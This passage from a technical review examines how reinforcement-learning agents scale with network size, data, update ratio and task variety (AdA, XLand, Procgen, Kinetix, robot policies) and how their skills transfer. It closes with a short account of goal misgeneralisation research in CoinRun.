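where D_min is the number needed however often the agent updates, and b and α are positive constants. Suppose an agent needs 500,000 interactions at σ = 1, of which 100,000 are unavoidable, and α is 0.5. At σ = 4, the remaining 400,000 fall to 200,000, so the total is 300,000. The agent needs 40% less data but makes 2.4 times as many updates.

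Rybkin and colleagues left the most demanding settings out of some of their fits and report that the fitted curves predicted those settings well. However, they kept network size fixed and did not test predictions over several orders of magnitude of compute. Their formula gives the resources needed to reach a chosen return, rather than the return a given budget will produce.

Fu and colleagues then varied network size too. They measured TD error both on the agent's stored experience and on similar experience held out of training. Larger batches reduced the training error at every network size. In small networks, however, they often increased the error on the held-out experience, a problem they call TD-overfitting. Large networks could use much larger batches before this happened.

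To find the cause, they trained a second critic to match the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, even a large second critic had a high error on held-out experience. When the main critic was large, a much smaller second critic could match its targets well. This is good evidence that the small networks struggled mainly because their targets were poor, not simply because they couldn't fit them. In a bootstrapping method, a larger network can therefore improve its own training data.

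Fu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the data needed to reach a target return:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each target return. Like the formula of Hilton and colleagues, this one adds a shortfall from a small network to a shortfall from another limited resource. Its average error was 10% on the combinations used in the fit and 18% on combinations outside their range. Compared with increasing both network size and σ as the formula recommends, increasing only network size took 11% more data, and increasing only σ took 26% more. Keeping the batch size fixed took only 3% more data, so tuning it precisely mattered less than balancing size and updates.

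These agents already used network designs that prevent many of the older failures. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained critics of different sizes on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Plain critics got worse as they grew, whether each agent learned one task or all nine. Critics with layer normalisation and residual connections improved steadily as they grew, and they did best when they also learned to assign probabilities to ranges of return. This also helps when tasks have different reward scales. With an ordinary squared error, a task with rewards ten times as large can produce a loss a hundred times as large and dominate learning.

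With the improved design, the performance of agents trained on a single task levelled off at about 64 million parameters, while agents trained on all the tasks together kept improving beyond 250 million. The multi-task agents also had more data in total, so variety may not be the only reason. In larger networks, the updates for different tasks conflicted less often, which supports the idea that extra capacity can reduce interference.

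The plain critics failed on nine tasks, but McLean and colleagues' plain networks improved with width on ten. The cause of the difference is unclear because the humanoid tasks involve controlling many more joints and the studies used different training settings. Still, the critics' failure shows that training on several tasks is not enough to make every large network work.

### Environment, algorithm or tuning?

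When a larger agent stops improving, it is often hard to rule out tuning as the cause. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes transformers trained on recorded play from many environments. Performance improved substantially from 32 million to 308 million parameters, then seemed to level off at 736 million. But because of limited memory, the largest network used a batch size of 384 instead of 1,024. The smaller batch could have caused the plateau, and the paper says more experiments are needed.

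The best setting can also change during a run. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) finds that a large fixed batch harms networks of every size, while larger networks benefit most from a batch that adapts during training and can grow large late in learning. A study that tested only fixed batches might conclude that larger networks cannot benefit from large batches.

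The algorithm is a better explanation than the tasks for the plain critics' decline, since Nauman and colleagues used a different network design and training loss and got steady improvement from larger networks on the same tasks.

The environment still affects which failure occurs. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three robot-control tasks and added controlled amounts of noise to observations and actions. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier settings. Methods that protect plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, especially with noisier observations. But combining two of those methods, resets and layer normalisation, worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest noisy settings,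 unstable TD learning became a bigger problem than gradual plasticity loss.

The Craftax reversal is the one most likely to be a property of the environment, because the proposed cause is a specific rule of the game. A2C, the algorithm in that study, may also contribute, since it learns mostly from what the current policy does and gets little practice at a skill once the policy drops it. Zheng and colleagues argue from the reversal that there may be no single scaling law for all environments. One reversal with one algorithm is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but it shows that a trend can be irregular at small budgets and regular at large ones. A regular trend could also become irregular if agents with much more compute discover a new strategy that makes some of their existing skills unnecessary, and a curve fitted before that discovery would not predict the change.

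## Do agents trained on many tasks improve steadily with size and with the variety of tasks?

Hilton et al. and Zheng et al. fitted their scaling laws to agents that each learned a single game. When one agent trains on many levels or tasks, researchers can also increase their variety. Experiments on variety range from adding levels to one game to training on billions of combinations of terrain, goals and rules.

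### More levels of one game

For each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels outside their training set. Every run lasted 200 million steps, so agents spent about 2 million steps on each level in the smallest set and about 2,000 in the largest.

The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's mean return on its training levels and its mean return on new ones. The gap was large in almost every game when the training set was small, because the agents had learned those particular levels instead of a general skill. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it.

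In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels raised the agent's return on the training levels. This is unusual, because a network that learns from labelled examples tends to do worse on its training data as the data grows and there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills from some levels help the agent with others.

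Extra levels can therefore improve test performance by closing the gap or by raising the training return. Once the gap has closed, they can help only by raising the training return, so a steep early rise in test return may not continue. Cobbe and colleagues plotted the results for every game but did not fit a formula to them. They also used one training length throughout, so their results can't provide the "exchange rate" between new problems and extra practice on old ones that a commenter on the 2021 proposal wanted.

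A small gap between training and test performance can also be misleading, because in some games the agents did badly on both. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues started every episode on the same level, and an agent that completed a level moved on to the next in a fixed sequence. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

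Cobbe and colleagues found that wider networks did better on unseen levels, but they trained all of these networks on 500 levels. They did not vary width and the number of levels together, so it remains unclear whether a larger network needs fewer levels.

### Varying the goals in XLand

A Procgen agent has the same aim on every level, but DeepMind's XLand agents had to pursue different goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained them on about 700,000 games, in many worlds and with various other players. Each agent could see its own goal and received a reward of 1 for every step on which it met that goal.

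Stooke and colleagues generated tasks to suit the agents' current abilities, because training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work well enough. They trained several generations of agents. Each generation learned partly by distillation, which trains a new network to copy the action probabilities of an older one. The final agents earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including Capture the Flag, which they had never played in training.

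This broad competence is hard to plot as a scaling curve. Stooke and colleagues rescaled scores on each task and tracked several percentiles across tasks. But they redefined the scale with each generation as the best agents improved, so the same score could represent different levels of skill in different generations.

### How the Adaptive Agent learns

The next XLand agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), had to discover new rules as well as pursue new goals. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AdA, added production rules to XLand. These rules change objects, and XLand-MiniGrid later adopted them.

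A program generates the tasks, much as in XLand-MiniGrid, and it can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different ones. Each task has a goal, a chain of one to four rules that leads to it, and distracting objects and dead ends. The program also hides a random part of the rules from the agent.

A trial is one attempt at a task and lasts 75 to 300 steps. An episode is one or more trials of the same task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can avoid a dead end it found earlier. At test time, its parameters do not change during an episode. Training episodes had one to six trials, and test episodes had up to 13. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because training across many tasks teaches the agent how to learn within a new one.

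AdA's memory is a transformer that stores internal activations from earlier steps and uses attention to look up the relevant ones. Bauer and colleagues compared it with a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed number of values that it updates at each step. The recurrent network could not adapt to these tasks, but adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's advantage.

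Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful, so AdA trains on tasks at the edge of its ability. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them. In no-op filtering, the agent and a policy that does nothing each attempt a task ten times. The task is used for training if the do-nothing policy scores poorly, the agent does not already do well, and the agent's scores vary enough. The other method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's estimates of future reward are still inaccurate in the last trial. Both methods worked much better than choosing tasks at random. The tasks they selected became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method selects for complexity directly.

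For the main test, Bauer and colleagues used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with worlds and combinations of goals and rules that were new to AdA. The score was AdA's reward in the last trial divided by the best reward of a copy that had trained further on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means that AdA matched that copy. AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, with especially large gains from the second trial.

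AdA and 100 people also attempted 30 tasks that the designers had written by hand. The agent improved over repeated trials at least as quickly as the people did. However, people could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player has to push two objects together with a third, which is extremely rare in the training tasks.

### AdA's scaling experiments

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of AdA's transformer, the length of its memory, and the number and complexity of its training tasks:

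| What varied | Values compared | Transformer parameters | Tasks in the pool | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Seven sizes | 6 to 265 million | 25 billion | 75 billion |
| Memory length | 600, 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200 steps | 23 million | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Number of tasks | Two pools | 23 and 75 million | 200 million or 25 billion | 25 billion |
| Terrain | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | 6 to 75 million | 200 to 250 million | 23 billion |

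Larger AdA networks scored higher after the same number of training steps, and their advantage grew when the agent had more trials. The advantage was also greater at the 20th percentile (the score an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks) than at the median. Larger networks therefore improved scores on the tasks where AdA scored lowest, as well as on typical ones.

Longer memory helped in a similar way. Thirteen trials of the maximum length take 3,900 steps, so a memory of 600 steps covers only two, while 4,200 steps covers them all. But performance over five trials kept improving as memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials take at most 1,500 steps.

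The reason may be that these lengths overstate how much the agent can easily recall. An agent with a memory of 1,800 steps directly stores activations from only 300. Information from earlier steps reaches it indirectly through the transformer's six layers, each of which extends the range by 300 steps. Bauer and colleagues think the agent uses the stored activations more easily than this indirect information.

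Each of these comparisons used a single random seed, because results had varied little between seeds during AdA's training. A small irregularity in one of the curves could therefore be noise.

### What a straight line on AdA's axes means

The graphs of network size and memory length have log(x) on the horizontal axis and −log(1 − y) on the vertical axis, where x is the size or length and y is the score. The results form roughly straight lines. An exactly straight line would have the equation

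−log(1 − y) = a·log(x) + b

where a is the slope and b is a constant. With natural logarithms, this is the same as

1 − y = e^(−b)·x^(−a)

The shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − y, is then a power law in x. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 are evenly spaced on the vertical axis because the shortfall halves each time. If three networks had those scores and each was ten times as large as the last, their points would lie on a straight line.

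Whether the line is straight depends on what counts as a perfect score. For language models, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable loss from the data. Bauer and colleagues instead set a perfect score of 1 using the rewards of the agent that had trained further on the test tasks. If the best possible reward were 10% higher, the shortfalls in the example would be 0.545, 0.318 and 0.205. They would shrink by factors of 1.71 and then 1.56, so the line would bend. An agent can also score more than 1 on a task, where −log(1 − y) is undefined, but this affects the graph only if the median or 20th-percentile score reaches 1.

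The paper describes its network sizes as covering three orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1,000, and later says two to three. The transformers actually range from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a factor of about 44. The whole networks, including the parts that process images, goals and rules, range from 41 million to 533 million parameters, a factor of 13.

Over such a range, a power law can be hard to distinguish from other curves. Suppose the score rises from 0.60 for the smallest network to 0.75 for the largest. For a network midway between them on a logarithmic scale, a power law for the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 predicts a score of 0.684, and a straight line for the score against the logarithm of size predicts 0.675. An experiment with one seed per size could easily miss that difference. For a network 44 times as large as the largest, the power law would predict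 0.84 and the straight line 0.90.

Bauer and colleagues say the roughly straight lines indicate a power law. They did not report its exponent or use the smaller networks to forecast the scores of the larger ones. They suggest that the lines are not quite straight because training had not finished and every network learned from the same teacher.

### The role of the teacher

For its first 4 billion steps, each network in the size comparison learned partly by distillation from the same earlier agent, which had 23 million transformer parameters. This teacher was almost four times the size of the smallest network and less than a tenth the size of the largest.

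In a separate experiment that included two-player tasks, Bauer and colleagues trained networks of 23 million and 265 million transformer parameters, each with and without a teacher. After 22 billion steps without a teacher, the larger network did worse than the smaller one, but with a teacher it did clearly better.

The larger network might have caught up without a teacher if it had trained for longer. Even so, AdA's size curve is weak evidence about agents that learn without a teacher, since larger networks may do better only when they have one.

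Distillation from a teacher also helped a student of the same size, even when the teacher's training counted toward the total experience. A second round helped further, but by less. Bauer and colleagues speculate that the student avoids harmful internal features that a network can acquire early in training. Nikishin and colleagues caused similar lasting damage in soft actor-critic agents by updating them too many times early in training.

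Networks of different sizes can also end up training on different tasks, because no-op filtering chooses tasks partly by how well the agent already does on them. A larger network that learns faster would receive harder tasks sooner. The curve therefore measures the combined effect of network size and the resulting differences in curriculum.

### Equal training and equal compute

A larger network uses more compute per step, so comparing networks after the same number of steps favours larger ones. Bauer and colleagues also compared the networks at an equal total compute of about 2×10²⁰ operations. In this comparison, the score rose with size up to about 57 million transformer parameters and fell for larger networks.

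With that much compute, the smallest network trained for 97 billion steps and the largest for 5 billion. The teacher was involved in the first 4 billion steps, so the largest network had about a billion steps to learn without it.

From the scaling laws for single games, we would expect a best network size at a given budget, and a bigger budget might favour a bigger network. But Bauer and colleagues compared the networks at only one total budget, and estimating an exponent for how the best size grows would require results at several.

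They also suspect that their software was inefficient when large networks chose actions one step at a time. From the smallest network to the largest, the compute for choosing an action rose 37-fold, while that for learning from a step rose only fourfold. When they counted only the compute for learning, performance still rose with network size, though less steeply than at an equal number of steps. Longer memory still helped, even at equal total compute.

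### Two pools of tasks

Bauer and colleagues built a smaller task pool from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and a larger one from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, where a game is a goal and its production rules. Both network sizes did better with the larger pool, especially at the 20th percentile.

The agents trained on less variety than these totals of 200 million and 25 billion tasks suggest. No-op filtering runs each accepted task for 30 episodes, and each episode lasts at least 75 steps. An agent can therefore train on at most about 11 million tasks in 25 billion steps, which is less than 6% of the smaller pool.

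The smaller pool had enough tasks for training, but its worlds and games repeated more often. An agent that trained on 11 million tasks would play each game about 220 times on average if there were 50,000 games, and about 22 times if there were 500,000. The tenfold increase in games and the 12.5-fold increase in worlds are probably better measures of the added variety than the 125-fold increase in tasks.

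The experiment also doesn't show which kind of variety helped, because the larger pool had a greater variety of goals, terrain and production rules. Zhang and colleagues call adding new goals and terrain task scaling, and adding new production rules environment scaling.

The larger network gained more from the larger pool. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting when the pool is small. But some of the difference may come from their logarithmic axis, which plots −log(1 − y) for a score of y. If the larger pool raises a small network's score from 0.70 to 0.75 and a large network's from 0.80 to 0.85, both gain 0.05, but the small network's shortfall from 1 falls by a sixth and the large network's by a quarter. The large network's gain would therefore look bigger on the graph, even without any extra overfitting.

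Two pools are too few to determine the shape of the curve, because a power law, a logarithmic curve and a curve that levels off soon after 25 billion tasks could all pass through the same two points.

### Variety and complexity

A large number of tasks may not be enough if they are all simple in the same way. Bauer and colleagues trained some agents on 50,000 games in a single empty room, where they never had to find their way around obstacles, and others on the same number of games in 4,000 worlds with varied terrain. To keep the number of tasks similar, they combined the games in the empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects.

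Performance kept improving up to at least 75 million transformer parameters with varied terrain, but began to fall beyond 42 million in the empty room. This fits McLean and colleagues' finding that large networks had fewer dormant neurons when they trained on more robot-arm tasks.

However, the two groups of agents had different teachers. The teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six generations that began with agents from the original XLand. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the teacher from that of the terrain. Each group also took its own test, so the experiment compares how the groups' performance changes with size, not how well they performed overall.

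### A trillion steps in a grid world

XLand-MiniGrid allows much longer training than AdA's, although with a much simpler agent. Nikulin and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a recurrent memory, then tested them on 4,096 tasks, with 25 trials each. Performance was far from optimal, particularly at the 20th percentile.

In their longest experiment, they trained agents for a trillion steps on the most diverse collection of one million rulesets, with three random seeds, but this did not significantly improve performance. AdA's teacher took a week to train for 25 billion steps, so a trillion steps at that speed would take about 40 weeks.

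More experience alone therefore did not keep this agent improving. The plateau may be weak evidence about the tasks themselves, since a plain recurrent memory also failed in the AdA experiments. Nikulin and colleagues did not test whether a larger network, a transformer memory or a curriculum would have prevented the plateau.

They also trained agents without certain types of goal, then tested them on those goals. A large gap remained on every collection, including the simplest. In another experiment, an agent that could see the goal and the rules trained on 65,536 tasks and attempted 1,024 new ones. It managed simple tasks, but its 20th-percentile score was close to zero.

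The collections differ in difficulty as well as variety. A cleaner test of variety would draw training sets of different sizes from a single collection and test every agent on the same tasks.

### Environments and reward functions in ColorGrid

ColorGrid makes it easier to vary environments without making them harder. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a simple test of adaptation. The agent moves around a square grid, and the reward at each step depends on which cell it is in. It aims to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there.

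Each environment arranges the cells differently, so any two cells can be neighbours. An agent that doesn't know the arrangement can rarely predict where a move will take it. A grid with n cells on each side has (n²)! arrangements, or about 6×10¹²⁰ for the nine-by-nine grid in the main experiment. Researchers can also generate an unlimited number of reward functions by assigning a random reward to each cell.

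Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of training environments and the number of reward functions separately, and gave the agent six episodes to adapt to each test task. Adding either improved performance on new tasks, but the gap between training and test performance closed only when the agent had trained on a diverse mixture of both.

This makes sense in ColorGrid, because an agent facing a new task has to learn both how the cells connect and which ones give high rewards. An agent trained on many reward functions but only one grid has had no practice at working out a new layout. The result suggests that a scaling law that covers variety might need a separate term for each kind.

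Grigsby and colleagues also trained agents without rewards, so that they could pursue many goals later. These agents adapted to new reward functions when trained in a single environment but failed when trained in several. The researchers then added a network that estimates the environment's current arrangement from the agent's recent moves. With it, test performance improved as the number of training tasks grew. The benefit of variety therefore depended on whether the agent could tell its environments apart.

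The agents in these experiments learned from recorded moves by a random policy instead of collecting their own experience, which removes one of the main sources of irregularity in reinforcement learning. Agents that explore for themselves might improve less smoothly with more environments.

### Other grid-world evidence

The number of training maps can matter a great deal when agents gather their own experience. In the grid-world experiments of *Latent learning* (2025), such agents normally trained on 3,072 maps. Reducing this to 100 severely impaired their test performance, even for agents that could retrieve past experiences. Agents that learned by imitating an expert trained on only 100 maps. Two map counts are too few to show whether performance improves steadily as maps are added.

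*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a more gradual trend in agents that trained on one group of tasks and then moved to another. The gap between their success at the end of the first group and at the start of the second shrank toward zero as the first group included more layouts, assignments of objects or topologies (patterns of connection). The same trend appeared with two training algorithms.

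But over a longer sequence of task groups, the agents trained on the most diverse tasks learned the least, at every network size in the study. Performance after one change of tasks could therefore rise with variety even when learning over many changes fell.

### A law for the number of environments

For agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, it appears that no researchers have published a law relating performance to the number of environments and tested it on more environments than they used to fit it. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of levels a thousandfold but did not fit a law. Bauer and colleagues compared only two task pools, and their agents had help from a teacher. Grigsby and colleagues varied environments and reward functions but did not forecast the effect of adding more.

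One possible law would extend the formula that Hilton and colleagues fitted to network size and experience:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E) + (M_c/M)^(α_M)

As before, I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions. M is the number of training environments, and M_c and α_M are new constants. The last term would shrink as variety increased, which fits the closing of the generalisation gap in Procgen. Nobody appears to have tested this formula, and the ColorGrid results suggest that a single count M may be too crude a measure of variety.

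To fit such a law, researchers would have to vary N, E and M together while keeping task difficulty constant. They would also have to count only the environments the agent trains on, since AdA's agents trained on a small fraction of their task pool.

Studies of language-model agents have varied the number of environments in finer steps. *RLVE* (2025) found that larger training collections consistently improved results on 50 held-out environments. *Agent-World* (2026) found that performance rose steadily up to 1,978 environments, though more slowly beyond 500. Those models had already learned from large amounts of text, so these results don't show whether agents trained from scratch would improve as steadily.

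## Does what is learned in some environments carry over to different ones?

Transfer is the effect of training in some environments on how well an agent performs, or how quickly it learns, in different ones. The effect can be negative. Studies differ in how similar the test environments are to the training environments, and success in similar environments is weak evidence of success in less similar ones.

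### Tests and scores

The easiest test of transfer uses new levels of the same game, such as new CoinRun layouts. A harder test uses new tasks from the same task space, such as the held-out tasks in XLand. The hardest changes the environment's rules or appearance, as when an agent trained on Pong has to play Seaquest.

Researchers can score any of these tests in three ways. The zero-shot score is the agent's result on its first attempt, with its parameters fixed. Learning speed comes from fine-tuning, which means training the agent further on the new task. If an untrained network needs D_new interactions to reach a chosen return and the pretrained one needs D_pre, the speed-up is

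S = D_new / D_pre

A value below 1 means the earlier training hindered the agent. Forgetting is the drop in the agent's score on its original tasks after it has trained on new ones.

An agent can score poorly on one measure and well on another. For example, it may fail completely at first and still learn ten times as fast as an untrained network. The speed-up also doesn't count the interactions used in pretraining. If pretraining takes 5 billion interactions and saves 200 million on each new task, the savings take 25 tasks to match the interactions used in pretraining.

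### First attempts in Kinetix

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on Craftax, built a space of tasks much more varied than Craftax in *Kinetix*. They trained agents on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics problems. Each scene consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent gets 1 point for success and loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one, with a small extra reward for moving the green shape closer to the blue one.

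These few parts can make a walking robot, a pinball table or a lorry. In the main experiments, the agent receives a list of each part's position, speed, mass and other properties instead of a picture, so it never has to cope with unfamiliar graphics, one of the difficulties of moving between video games.

A random generator produces many useless levels. The one in Kinetix discards levels that solve themselves when the agent does nothing, but it can't tell which of the others are impossible. Matthews and colleagues therefore calculated each level's learnability,

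p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is zero if the agent always or never succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. At regular intervals, the researchers scored 12,288 random levels and kept the 1,024 with the highest learnability for training.

The test set contains 74 hand-designed levels, including versions of standard robot-control tasks. The levels come in three sizes, from small ones with at most one joint to large ones with up to six. The agents did not train on these levels, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them. Kinetix therefore tests agents on new tasks from the same space as their training levels, with the same physics and scoring rules.

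Matthews and colleagues trained separate agents on small, medium and large levels, with 5 billion interactions and five random seeds for each size. On small levels, the agents soon solved most of the test set at the first attempt, and on medium levels they solved a smaller share. On large levels, the success rate rose very slowly and sometimes fell. One likely reason is that large random levels are more often impossible to solve, so the agent gets less useful practice.

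On fixed sets of 1,000 random levels, however, success rose steadily at every size. The agents improved more regularly on the kind of level they trained on than on hand-designed levels. Sampling noise may explain part of the difference. The 74 hand-designed levels are split into three sets of about 25, so one level can change a set's success rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in a set of 1,000. But success on one medium level, which tests control of a thruster, declined during training, and Matthews and colleagues suspect that a bias in the training levels was the cause.

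Varied training levels helped little unless they were selected. Agents trained on unselected random levels did worse at every size than agents trained on selected ones, and on large levels they did worse than a policy that acts at random.

Another experiment tested whether the agent had learned to steer machines in general. The researchers put a single machine in the middle of a level, with a target out of reach at the top, and measured how closely the machine's horizontal position followed the target's. The agent trained on medium levels steered a car and a thruster-driven machine very well, and a snake somewhat less well. It also tended to move 2,000 randomly assembled machines towards the target, but less reliably.

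### Fine-tuning and forgetting in Kinetix

The benefits of pretraining were clearer after fine-tuning. Matthews and colleagues took the agent trained on medium levels, fine-tuned a separate copy on each large test level, and compared the copies with networks trained from scratch. Overall, the copies did much better. They learned to control difficult versions of a hopping robot and a walking robot, which the networks trained from scratch could not do consistently. The pretrained agent had solved neither level before fine-tuning, so its zero-shot score did not reflect this benefit. On one level with large obstacles, though, fine-tuning was slower than learning from scratch.

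In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Backing away loses reward, so ordinary training discourages it. An agent that started untrained never reached the target in a billion steps. An agent pretrained on large levels succeeded on about 5% of its first attempts, and a small amount of fine-tuning made it reliable.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time gets an average of five successes to learn from in 100 attempts, and has only a 0.6% chance of getting none. A small change in zero-shot success, from 0 to 5%, can therefore decide whether fine-tuning works at all. The speed-up has no finite value here because the untrained network never succeeded. Matthews and colleagues saw this behaviour on only 2 of the 74 levels, and the pretrained agent in the Car-Ramp experiment came from a single seed.

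In one run designed to test forgetting, the agent trained on small levels for 5 billion steps, on medium levels for 1 billion, and then on small levels again for 1 billion. Its success on the medium test levels improved slightly during the first period and more during the second, but fell when it went back to small levels. The drop could be due to forgetting or plasticity loss, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

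Kinetix provides no evidence on how transfer changes with network size. The main experiments used one small network, with two transformer layers followed by five ordinary layers of 128 neurons.

### Variants of one game, and many games at once

Atari games have alternative modes and difficulty settings, which researchers can use to test transfer between variants of the same game. *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained an actor-critic agent called IMPALA on several variants of a game, then fine-tuned it on variants it had not seen. The amount of pretraining data was the same regardless of the number of variants, so any benefit came from variety rather than extra training. Agents trained on more variants generalised better, and their advantage could persist through 200 million frames of fine-tuning. Larger networks became critical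 to good performance as the number of variants grew.

Keeping to one game limits interference between tasks. Unrelated games have less in common, and training on them together can worsen results. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early test with an image encoder, the part of a network that turns pictures into features. The encoder was trained on recorded demonstrations from several environments, and separate agents then used it unchanged. In simulated control tasks, an encoder trained on four environments also helped agents learn in others. In Atari, an encoder trained on eight games together gave worse results on three of them than encoders trained on one game each.

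*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) describes a single model that learned to play 41 Atari games from recordings of both expert and weaker play. Gato, a DeepMind model from the same year with about 1.2 billion parameters, was trained on robot control and language as well as games. Its designers hypothesised that such a general agent could adapt to many more tasks with little extra data.

Results on many games depend heavily on the method. On 40 games with recordings of mixed quality, the agent in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task* (2022) scored about 2.5 times as high as the Decision Transformer. The offline Q-learning agent used one shared encoder and a separate output for each game. Fine-tuning kept the encoder and trained new layers on top.

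Joint training still caused serious problems in 2025. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that the performance of UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, degrades severely when a single network learns many Atari games. The paper compares its own multi-task agent, ScaleZero, with UniZero agents that each specialise in one game, and it treats these specialists as an upper bound. This shows that joint training was far from an obvious advantage.

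Training on several bodies at once had mixed results in Kinetix. Matthews and colleagues trained one agent to control seven simulated bodies, using 500 million steps in total, or about 71 million per body if divided equally. They compared it with specialists trained for 100 million steps each. The joint agent learned to control every body competently, and it learned some, such as a walker, better because it also trained on the others. But a specialist learned any one body in fewer steps than the joint agent needed in total.

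What a network learns in pretraining also affects how far the benefit extends. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several objectives by pretraining a network on 10 million recorded steps from 50 Atari games. Learning to identify objects and predict how scenes change helped across different kinds of environment, while learning which object the player controls, or what earns reward, helped only in environments similar to the original games. Testing only on similar games could therefore favour an objective that transfers poorly to less similar ones.

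### Unseen objects for a simulated robot

A robot experiment shows how strongly transfer can depend on the kind of variety in training. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) started from a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, so it is only indirect evidence about small agents trained from scratch. In simulation, this base policy succeeded on about 30% of the tasks, which involved picking up household objects.

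In one of their methods, Korniak and colleagues keep the base policy fixed and use the robot's attempts to train a critic that estimates the return of each movement. The policy then proposes 32 movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. The researchers trained the critic on one, four or eight objects, with one scene for each, and tested the robot on eight objects it had not practised with.

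After training on one or four objects, the robot did worse on the unseen objects than it had with the base policy alone, but after training on eight, it did better. Had the experiment stopped at four objects, this kind of training would have appeared to harm transfer.

Eight objects also gave the robot twice as many practice attempts as four. We can separate variety from practice by comparing eight objects in one scene each with one object in eight scenes, since both gave the robot the same number of attempts. The robot scored 9.4 percentage points higher on unseen objects when trained on more objects, and 6.6 points higher on unseen scenes when trained on more scenes.

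In a larger experiment, Korniak and colleagues increased the number of objects and scenes together, from 1 task to 144. The methods that used a critic eventually beat the base policy by up to 58 points in unseen scenes and 39 points on unseen objects. A simpler method, which trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts, transferred much less well.

The results for individual objects suggest that similarity matters more than the number of objects. With the fixed policy and learned critic, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew to 144 tasks. That set was the first to include soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, which have a similar shape. It also came with more rounds of training, so the new objects may not explain the whole gain. With a method that also updates the policy, success on forks and knives improved once the robot had practised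 with spatulas but levelled off at 64 tasks, so extra practice alone evidently did not help with every object.

On LIBERO, another set of robot tasks, training on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on unseen ones. The unseen tasks often involved quite different goals and movements.

The experiments also show that early results on a new task can be a poor guide to later ones. Korniak and colleagues reused a critic trained on 64 tasks to help the robot learn new ones. At first, the robot succeeded much more often with this critic than with a new one, but the new critic caught up after one round of training and then overtook it. The researchers suggest that the old critic may have lost plasticity.

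### Competence with the wrong target

An agent's skills can transfer to a new environment even if it pursues the wrong target there. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

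Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Formally, it occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is a record of the agent's behaviour. The left side is the probability of that behaviour under a range of policies that each pursue some reward. The right side is its probability under a range of policies that pursue none. The inequality therefore separates an agent that heads for the wrong place from one that has simply stopped functioning.

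The success rate can fail to show whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin on 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it on 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that went straight for the coin but died on 41% of levels would also score about 59%.

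Langosco and colleagues therefore measured failures from dying or getting stuck separately from failures where the agent reached the end of the level without the coin. The distinction also affects how to interpret the power law that Hilton and colleagues found for CoinRun's fail-to-success ratio. If the coin was in its usual place, an agent that had only learned to reach the end of the level would have fitted that curve just as well.

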